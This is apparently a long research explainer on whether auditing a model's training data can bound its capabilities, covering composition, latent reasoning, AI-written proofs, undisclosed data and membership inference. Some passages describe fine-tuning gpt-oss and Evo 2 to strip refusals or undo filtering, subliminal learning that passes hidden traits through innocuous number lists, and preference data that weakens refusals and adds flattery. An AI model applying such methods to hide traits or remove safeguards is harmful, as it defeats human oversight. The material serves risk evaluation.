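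Other abilities aren't tied to any one topic or form. Adapting an example, reversing an operation and following a procedure appear in text on many subjects. Attribution studies suggest that models learn calculation methods from such varied documents.

Arbitrary facts seem to transfer much less. However skilled a model is with old text, it can't infer the year a later treaty was signed, and vintage models recalled almost nothing that happened after their cutoffs. The absence argument is therefore stronger for a specific fact that nobody could guess than for a skill.

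### Whether distance predicts transfer

An auditor would like to predict whether a model can do a task from how far the task is from the training data. Studies of languages give this idea some support. Zhou and colleagues found that the more two languages differed in syntax, the less similar their models' internal representations were, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 36 pairs. Syntactic difference predicted this similarity better than the quality of the models did.

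Similarity between languages can matter less than the amount of training text in the target language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on labelling parts of speech in other languages. The larger RoBERTa model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the amount of training text in each language and −0.30 with the language's distance from English. For the smaller BERT model, the two correlations were about equally strong, at 0.34 and −0.33.

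Shared wording is another possible measure. In Liu's study, 17 percent of the six-character sequences in the annals for years up to 1820 also occurred in the training data, compared with 2 to 4 percent for years after the 1840s, and the model predicted the later annals less well. But a model trained on books up to 1644 needed 17 percent more bits to encode the annals after 1840 than one trained on books up to 1840, although neither corpus was meant to cover those years. Training on the official prose of the period evidently helped, even where the events were new.

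The style of test questions also affects English models' scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, in the style of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent.

The ranking of two models can even reverse. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a test from texts published between 1831 and 1930, and scored models by which answer they assigned the highest probability. On questions about knowledge and inference, talkie scored 44.0 percent and its modern twin 34.1 percent. On filling in missing text, they scored 39.5 and 18.2 percent. Some of talkie's lead may come from memorization, because many of the test's texts came from a library collection of the kind talkie trained on.

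These distance measures help explain results on average, but none gives auditors a distance beyond which they can rule out transfer. Python is extremely far from 1920s English prose by any of them, yet the vintage models solved a few Python problems once they had examples to copy. A distance measure could still help auditors decide which missing subjects to test first.

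## Composition: results that no document states

Composition means combining separately learned pieces into a result that no training document states. For example, a model might convert European shoe sizes to Japanese ones by way of American sizes. Like transfer, composition can make the no-derivation premise false, but in composition everything the model needs is in the corpus. The auditor may even have read all the relevant pages without noticing what they together imply.

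Composition takes two main forms. In chaining, the model joins facts, so that if A leads to B and B leads to C, it concludes that A leads to C. The other form is inference from scattered evidence. For example, a hundred delivery notes giving driving times from a warehouse to various towns would together reveal roughly where the warehouse is, though none gives its address.

### Why an auditor can't check every combination

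A million facts form about 500 billion pairs (1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2). Šuppa and colleagues estimated that having a model sort short extracts costs $3.42 per thousand. At that price, checking every pair would cost about $1.7 billion, and there are over 300,000 times as many sets of three. A million facts is also a small number, since a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than a billion simple ones.

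Most pairs of facts are unrelated, so an auditor could skip them. Two facts form a chain only if the second begins where the first ends. If each person, place or thing has ten facts attached to it, a million facts form only about ten million two-step chains, which a computer could list. But each further step multiplies the number by ten, so there are about 10¹⁵ chains of ten steps. Conclusions that rest on scattered evidence are even harder to audit, because any group of facts might matter, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 facts from a million.

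An auditor worried about one particular result could work backwards from it and search the corpus for the facts needed to derive it. This is sensible, but it only covers the derivations the auditor can think of.

### Inferring a hidden fact from scattered evidence

If a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from a corpus, hints may remain, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory methods. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) used harmless facts to test whether a model could piece such hints together.

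In their main task, the researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,045 examples per city, which gave distances and directions between the labelled city and other, named cities. One distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, so no single example identified it, but three distances are normally enough to fix its location. The named cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't just pick a close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had memorised.

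The researchers then asked ten fine-tuned models what City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no chance to write out their reasoning. On average, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a typical food of City 50337, with the other options coming from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57 percent.

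The other four tasks had nothing to do with geography:

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Results of coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but its probabilities usually distinguished a 70 percent coin from an 80 percent one |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic rules | Each rule, such as "add 14" | Stated most of the simple rules, struggled with those that multiply and then add |
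| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed rules | Which two of five rules they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values was odd or even | Whether each value was 0 or 1 | Gave the right value a probability of 80 percent on average |

The coin task is good evidence that the models combined many examples, since it takes at least 122 flips to tell those two coins apart with 90 percent confidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. On every task, putting up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on them, though here too the model couldn't write out its reasoning.

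I doubt that these results tell us much about deleted facts, because GPT-3.5 had already been trained on facts about Paris. It only had to infer that City 50337 was Paris, whereas a deleted fact would be missing under every name. The arithmetic tasks come closer to something new, since models also learned rules with unusual constants, such as "add 883". The training data was also unrealistically helpful because it consisted entirely of hints, which in a real corpus would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that a dangerous subject would require.

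Attempts to get similar results from other models have only partly succeeded. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When they fine-tuned it by training small add-ons to every layer, the model inferred almost nothing. With an add-on in one well-chosen layer, it did well on the rule "multiply by 3 and add 2" and had some success with Tokyo. An auditor who had tried only the first method would have concluded that the model couldn't make these inferences.

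When the method worked, the add-on had mostly learned to add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues suggest that this pushes the model towards a concept it already has. If they are right, the method would not work this way on a model with no concept of the deleted fact, which gives some reassurance to developers who filter training data.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which always answers in German. They put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt and asked the model for its own name. When the replies were in German, it often answered Pangolin, but it mostly failed to name the other two. Models can also pick up much vaguer patterns. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier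 work in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act more generally as if it were from that era.

### Chaining facts stored in the weights

Models are surprisingly bad at chaining two facts when they have to answer immediately, in a single pass. This is despite the fact that chaining looks easier than inference from scattered evidence, since the corpus states both facts.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked two-step questions, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data included 450 worked examples of these questions, and the test used 243 others. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, but their immediate answers to the two-step questions were no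 better than chance.

How well the models combined two facts depended heavily on where they had learned them. When both facts had appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B, the only model tested this way, did better than chance. It also beat chance when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining, correctly answering about 20 percent of questions such as "Who created Nadia's favourite programming language?" It knew only about 65 percent of the pretraining facts to begin with, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs it could have.

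Two studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch to find out why chaining fails. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. Their explanation is that the model's lower layers, which process the text first, look up the first fact correctly, but the upper layers have mostly learned to output answers rather than look up another fact. Running the text through the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

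In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) invented a world of 1,000 entities, divided into two separate halves, and taught their models 10,000 facts about it. The two-step training examples came from only one half. On two-step questions about the other half, three existing model designs answered at most 1.2 percent correctly. A new design, which turns the intermediate answer back into a token before the second step, answered almost all of them correctly in two of its three versions when trained only to predict final answers.

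Language models train to predict every token, though, and when trained this way, the best version reached a peak average accuracy of 78 percent and then declined. Its final accuracy ranged from 14 to 86 percent across runs, even though it could still recall both facts. The failure to chain facts therefore seems to depend on a model's design and training, so an auditor can't assume that the next model will share it.

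Larger models are better at composition. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the "compositionality gap", the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it can do both steps separately. On four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that a national park is in, the gap fell from 72 percent for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39 percent for the one with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the gap didn't shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

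A model can also answer correctly without combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name may have appeared near "United States" in the training data often enough for a model to answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore left out questions where the first and last items might have appeared together in training.

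Ryan Greenblatt made such shortcuts unlikely by asking odd questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), he reports these results for immediate answers:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
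| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. The scores for the two newer models come from prompts that had the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information, but they give the model more text to process before it answers, and they raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 percent. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. Even so, scores have risen steeply since GPT-4, and developers have released much stronger models since he ran these tests.

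### Chaining facts in the prompt

When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them, but it still has to connect them. Allen-Zhu (2025), a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, tested this skill with perhaps the simplest possible question. The prompt lists three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, names one of the first three who was born in the same year. The model then has to give the birth year of one of the other three. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 percent.

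He trained 64 models from scratch, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens. With nothing else in the prompt, almost all of them scored within five points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter models with the standard transformer design did better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when he mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models almost always repeated a birth year correctly when the prompt stated it directly.

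Other models of similar size do better, so this is not a fixed limit for 8-billion-parameter models. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on relationships that a short prompt implied but didn't state, such as who is older than whom. The larger models answered reliably in most of the 14 settings. Differences in training are one likely reason for the better results. Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pretraining, and they had about one-fifteenth as many training tokens as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which belongs to one of the model families in the other study. He suggests including examples of reasoning early in pretraining.

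Facts in the prompt matter to an auditor mainly because a model can put them there itself. When it writes out its reasoning, any fact it states from its weights becomes part of the text it is working from.

### Writing out the steps

Models can avoid most of these failures by writing down the intermediate answer. A model asked where Russ's spouse was born first writes that Russ is married to Hay, and then has only a one-step question left, where Hay was born. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, this alone raised the models' accuracy from chance to high on the same questions and facts.

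Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared ordinary models with reasoning models of the same generation. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. GPT-4o failed on 49 percent of the two-step questions whose steps it could do separately, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed on 18 percent. DeepSeek's ordinary model failed on 41 percent, and its reasoning model failed on 31 percent. Since OpenAI doesn't publish how it built its models, other differences between them may explain part of the improvement.

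This makes single-pass failures a poor basis for an upper bound. They would be relevant to a model that had to answer immediately, but most users let models reason for as long as they need. A low score on a test that leaves no room for reasoning, such as the usual WMDP tests, doesn't rule out that the model could reach the answer by reasoning in writing. The same is true of the chance-level scores of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

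Long chains are still difficult because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To get much further, it needs some way to detect and correct its mistakes.

### New proofs

Mathematics is where AI models have gone furthest beyond what their training data states. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture, made by Leslie Valiant, had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). It concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers in the same way as the determinant, but with plus signs throughout. According to the conjecture, no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent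 of an *n* by *n* table in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰.

Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. This is faster than any polynomial *n*ᵏ, because *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* log *n*) and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any multiple of log *n*. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

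Even a perfect search of both companies' training data beforehand would have found no proof of this conjecture, because nobody had one. An auditor relying on the absence argument would have concluded that neither model could produce a proof, but both did on the same day. Nobody could have supplied the proof at the time of use either, so of the argument's four premises, only "no derivation" can have failed.

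An audit might not have found even the methods needed for the proof. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. But the two proofs share some ideas, so parts of the argument may have been implicit in the existing literature, where two models could find them separately.

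Another case is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI released the proof in October as one of 372 mathematical results. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said the proof used a completely new and bizarre code, unlike the ones specialists had been using. Her husband quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). A search of the corpus for that code would presumably have found nothing either.

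These proofs are the strongest evidence against assuming that a model cannot produce a result missing from its training corpus. But mathematics is unusually well suited to deriving new results. A theorem follows from axioms and definitions already in the corpus, so a model needs no further facts about the world to prove it. Mistakes also matter less when a computer can check each attempt, because the model can discard thousands of failures and keep the one that works. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with versions that a computer can check.

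### Details that are hard to deduce

Someone defending the absence argument can reply that hazardous practical work is different because it depends on specific quantities, conditions and techniques that people found by trial and error. These details don't follow from general principles, so a model can't work them out by reasoning if the corpus doesn't contain them. A computer program can't confirm a guess either, because that takes a laboratory.

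I think this reply is largely right about arbitrary facts. Models trained only on historical text recalled almost nothing that happened after their cutoffs, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not work out the missing biology from the ordinary biology they had read. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all of these models were small by current standards and mostly had to answer without reasoning. But a better reasoner would also struggle to infer a fact that nothing else in the corpus bears on.

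Many practical details are not arbitrary, though, in the way that a safe's combination is, which can't be worked out even from a thousand other combinations. A chemist can estimate the boiling point of an obscure solvent fairly well from related compounds. Other details leave traces, as the position of City 50337 did in thousands of distances. An auditor can learn from a search that a detail is missing, but still has to determine by other means whether a model could calculate it, estimate it from similar cases or infer it from its effects.

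A model may also be useful without the missing detail. It could narrow a wide range of possibilities to a few for a person with a laboratory to test, then interpret the results and suggest what to try next. The experiments would supply the missing fact and let the model discard failed attempts, as a proof checker does, but they would be far slower, more expensive and riskier. This breaks the closed-book premise rather than the no-derivation premise, but the person still gets the result.

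The reply therefore supports a narrower bound than an auditor would like. If a search with good recall finds no trace of a detail, and specialists agree that nobody could estimate it, the auditor can reasonably say that the model can't state that detail from memory. Finding out how much the missing detail would slow down a capable person who has the model's help requires a separate test with people.

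## Training data that was never disclosed

A model that seems to have worked something out may instead have learned it from data that nobody searched. The absence argument works only if the audit covers everything the model learned from. Most audits cover only pretraining text, and often only part of it.

### What an audit of pretraining text leaves out

| Data | What it can add | Why an outsider may never see it |
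|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Worked answers, sometimes by specialists | The developer may keep them private |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Skill at whatever the tasks reward, and any facts in the tasks | The model writes much of the text during training |
| Synthetic text from another model | Anything the other model learned | The other model has its own training corpus |
| Licensed and user data | Specialist publications, private documents, unpublished research | Contracts and privacy |
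| Training by third parties after release | Anything | Even the developer may not know about it |

Developers' descriptions of these kinds of data can be very brief. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the post-training data for two downloadable models as "a wide range of problems from coding, math, science, and more." A reader can't tell whether the science problems included any chemistry. Disclosure laws in Europe and California would not require a much fuller description.

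OpenAI also taught these models to use a web browser during post-training. A model that can open live web pages while it trains may work from some text that nobody selected in advance. The developer could log the pages, but an outside auditor would need that log as well as the training data.

User data is especially hard to audit because some of it exists nowhere else. If a scientist pastes an unpublished result into a chat and the developer later trains on the conversation, auditors won't find the result by searching the public web.

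### Training that teaches and training that elicits

Later training can teach a model new things or only bring out what it already knew. An incomplete audit matters much more when the training teaches new things. Suppose a model refuses to answer chemistry questions, and someone trains it to stop refusing, using examples that contain no chemistry. If it then answers correctly, it must have already known the chemistry, and a good audit of the earlier data could have predicted this. If the person used chemistry textbooks instead, the earlier data may have contained no chemistry for an audit to find.

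An auditor who has the later training data can check whether it contains the answers. Without the data, the auditor can look at how quickly a capability appears. O'Brien and colleagues used a version of this test when they trained models further on unrelated Wikipedia text. The extra training restored hidden biology knowledge but not missing knowledge.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt. The 100 million attempts in Beam's training could then have conveyed at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, and probably much less, since repeated attempts at a task often have the same result. This is a slow way to teach arbitrary facts, but the limit is still too high to be useful, because it is about 245 times the generous allowance of 408,000 bits for all the answers to WMDP's chemistry questions. The limit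 also leaves out facts stated in the tasks, and a model may discover by trial and error a method that no document describes.

### gpt-oss after further training

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered harmful content, particularly about hazardous biology, from the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But anyone can download gpt-oss and train it on other data, so before the release OpenAI trained a copy of the larger model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology. It wanted to estimate what an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars could achieve.

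The researchers compared this copy with o3, one of the leading closed models at the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The copy did worse than o3 on three of four in-house tests and one point better on the fourth. The two models averaged about the same on four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" threshold even after this training.

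Wallace and colleagues attribute the copy's improvement partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater capability. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the copy beat human experts, so much of that gain presumably came from eliciting capability the released model already had. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the copy still did worse than experts, even though some of the extra training had targeted that skill.

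The effect of the reduction in biology data is unclear. OpenAI's o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, and OpenAI did not halve o4-mini's biology data. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but once they had removed its refusals too, the two models scored about the same. This comparison tests the halving more than the filtering of hazardous text, and halving is a small change. In the trivia experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, halving the documents would lower accuracy by only about three points (10 × log₁₀ 2), which other differences between the models could easily hide.

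OpenAI's exercise gives an upper bound on what gpt-oss can do, but only for the methods, data and budget that OpenAI used in 2025. The bound comes from training and testing the model, so it doesn't depend on a complete audit of the corpus.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, other animals and plants. This is close to the best case for the absence argument, because the developers excluded the data deliberately and said what they had excluded. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as its main test model partly for this reason.

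Further training can undo at least some of the effect of filtering. In 2025, Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 on the kind of genome that had been filtered out and improved some of its dual-use capabilities, meaning those useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. Maiwald and colleagues, who describe this result, note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the improvement could be most of what the filter had prevented or only a small part of it. They could measure full recovery in their own protein models only because those models had unfiltered counterparts.

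### Traits that pass through innocuous data

Even complete disclosure may not be enough if people can't see what the data will teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), along with their own experiments. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
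2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and then ask it for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names the teacher's animal much more often than it did before. An auditor who read all 10,000 training examples would find only numbers.

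Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank determines how many numbers it contains. The table shows how often a student model based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before the training, it mentioned them 8.9 percent of the time.

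| Rank of the add-on | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The effect never appeared for some animals, such as dolphins, or in the model Llama 3.1.

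These results suggest that subliminal learning is less of a threat for models whose developers train all the weights. They don't show whether the same is true of OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is also popular with people who modify downloadable models, and auditors are least likely to know about that kind of training.

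A liking for wolves is also very different from knowledge of chemistry, because the student already knew what wolves were and the number lists only made it more likely to mention them. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their experiments give no reason to think that a student could learn an unfamiliar melting point from lists of random numbers. A hidden change in willingness to help seems more plausible, since that is also a tendency rather than a fact.

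Other methods may detect such signals. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that the trait passes through the numbers that the teacher and student would predict differently, and that leaving these numbers out of training removed the effect. But identifying them requires both models, so an auditor with only the text could not find them.

### Predicting what preference data will change

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has had some success in using a model to inspect data. *Predictive Data Debugging* examines preference data, which is pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers train a model on these pairs to make it more likely to write the better kind of response. Before this training, Goodfire runs the pairs through a model and records which concepts are active inside it. It then uses the concepts that distinguish the better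 responses from the worse ones to predict which behaviours will become more or less common.

The predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in what the models learned. Most of the examples come from Dolci, an open set of about 260,000 pairs that the Allen Institute used for its OLMo models. Goodfire found several effects in it that the dataset's creators almost certainly did not intend:

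- Models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, partly because some preferred responses went along with requests presented as fiction.
- They gave more links when people asked for help on sensitive topics, but the links were almost always invented.
- They flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although flattery did not increase overall.

To check the method, the researchers also planted references to goblins in some of the responses. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, even on unrelated subjects. The method identified the planted data, and the researchers removed the effect.

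The results on harmful requests are especially relevant to auditors because a keyword search could find the prompts about harmful subjects but wouldn't show that training on the pairs would weaken the model's refusals. Goodfire traced this effect to particular examples and corrected it without losing the gains in general performance. It could only partly correct the invented links and the flattery.

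Goodfire's method partly addresses the concern about subliminal learning, because it inspects data through a model instead of relying on what a person can see. But the goblins were visible to a human reader, so finding them doesn't show that the method would detect a trait hidden in number lists. The method also predicts changes in behaviour, not knowledge. It might predict that a model will become more willing to discuss chemistry, but not whether its answers will be right. An auditor needs the preference data to use the method, so it is more useful to developers than to outsiders.

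### Testing whether a model trained on a text

An outsider without access to the corpus can try to infer from the model's outputs whether the corpus included a particular text. Researchers call this membership inference. The usual clue is the model's loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on documents in the corpus, so a low loss suggests that the text was one of them.

A model may have a low loss on a text it never trained on because the text is easy to predict. For example, it could predict most of a safety leaflet it had never seen, because thousands of other leaflets use the same phrases.

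In September 2026, Ke, Liu and colleagues proposed a correction in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy equals the loss the model would have on average if its own probabilities were correct, so a loss far below the entropy is suspicious. The score is

score = average loss − 0.5 × average entropy

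and a lower score is stronger evidence that the model trained on the text. Suppose a leaflet and a private letter both have an average loss of 2.0, but the average entropy is 1.8 for the leaflet and 3.0 for the letter. The leaflet scores 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the letter 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. Loss alone can't separate them, but the corrected score points to the letter. The researchers count only the first occurrence of each token, because repeated words are easier to predict.

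In November, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, addressed long documents, where the evidence may come from only a few passages. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the document into chunks, and combine several measures of loss into one score for each chunk.
2. Calculate *p* for each chunk, which is roughly the share of chunks from documents known to be unused that score at least as high.
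3. Convert each *p* to cot(π*p*) and average the results to get a score for the document.
4. Compare this score with the scores of other documents known to be unused.

The third step keeps ordinary chunks from obscuring a striking one. If seven chunks have a *p* of 0.5 and one has a *p* of 0.01, the plain average is 0.44, which looks unremarkable. The conversion turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.01 into 31.8, so the document scores about 4, well above the 0 it would score if all eight chunks were ordinary. The last step gives the document a *p*-value of (1 + *k*)/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of unused documents and *k* is the number of those that score at least as high as it does. If one of 99 unused documents scores higher, the *p*-value is 2/100, or 0.02.

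The table shows the share of training texts that each method finds when it wrongly flags 1 or 5 percent of texts not used in training. Flagging texts at random would find 1 or 5 percent of the training texts, respectively.

| Method | Texts | Found at 1% false positives | Found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Wikipedia, pretraining | not given | 22.0% |
| Ke and colleagues | Stack Exchange, pretraining | not given | 14.4% |
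| Ke and colleagues | Seven sources in the Pile, pretraining | not given | 16.4% |
| Niu and colleagues | Scientific papers, pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Niu and colleagues | Synthetic text, fine-tuning | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Niu and colleagues | Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning | 53.5% | 82.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models and text lengths differ. In the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange tests, the texts used in training are also older than the unused ones, so a method can raise its score by detecting newer subjects. The Pile test avoids this by taking both groups from the same sources, but computer code raises its average considerably. On the largest model, the method found 66.0 percent of the used texts from GitHub, but only 11.8 percent from arXiv (scientific papers) and 7.7 percent from PubMed Central (biomedical papers). The average for the six sources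 other than GitHub was 10.1 percent.

Repetition makes it much easier to detect that a text was in the training data. Ke and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on 56 texts and compared its loss on them with its loss on 55 similar texts they had held back. The difference was 0.04 before training, 0.94 after eight passes and 2.63 after 16. A document that appears once in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens may leave very little trace.

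Fine-tuning often repeats a small set of examples, which may be why the medical records were so much easier to detect than the papers. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because one model went through the medical records twice and another went through the synthetic text ten times. These tests may work best on post-training data, which corpus audits most often miss. The auditor still needs the suspected text, access to the model's token probabilities and, for the fine-tuning tests, the original model for comparison.

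### How little a negative result shows

A membership test treats a text as absent from the training data unless there is strong evidence that the model trained on it. A text that the test doesn't flag may therefore still have been in the training data.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model was trained on a certain paper, and tests for it with the November method at a 1 percent false positive rate. If the test flags the paper, the probability rises to 0.156/(0.156 + 0.01), or 94 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.844/(0.844 + 0.99), or 46 percent.

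A flag is less convincing when the model was unlikely to have trained on the paper. If the auditor initially puts the probability of training at 5 percent, a flag raises it only to about 45 percent. An auditor who tests 1,000 papers the model didn't train on should expect about ten false alarms at this error rate. Niu and colleagues therefore limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged papers to 10 percent. Their procedure flagged only 11 to 13 percent of the papers even when the model had trained on all of them.

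Testing a whole collection at once comes closer to giving evidence that a model did not train on it. Niu and colleagues compared the scores of a group of papers with those of papers known to be unused. When the model had trained on half of a group of 100 papers, the test detected a difference every time. If a similar test found no difference for another group of 100, the model probably did not train on half of them, provided it had seen papers about as often as in the experiment. But the test is much weaker when the model trained on only a few of the documents. In the experiment with synthetic text, it detected a difference in only 9 to 26 percent of groups in which a tenth of the documents were in the training data.

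Differences in topic or date can also affect the scores, so the auditor needs texts that closely resemble the suspected ones but were not used in training. Documents published after the model's release were certainly not used, but they may cover newer subjects.

Even a perfect test would show only that the model never trained on the particular texts the auditor supplied. The model could still have learned the same hazardous chemistry from a paraphrase, a translation or a document the auditor had never heard of.

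### The dispute over Claude's CRISPR-like finding

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes, but as of early October nobody knew what the new system does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

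Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, according to the CNN report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

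Anthropic denied that the team's conversations were the source, saying that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. The New York Times reported this in September in a story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

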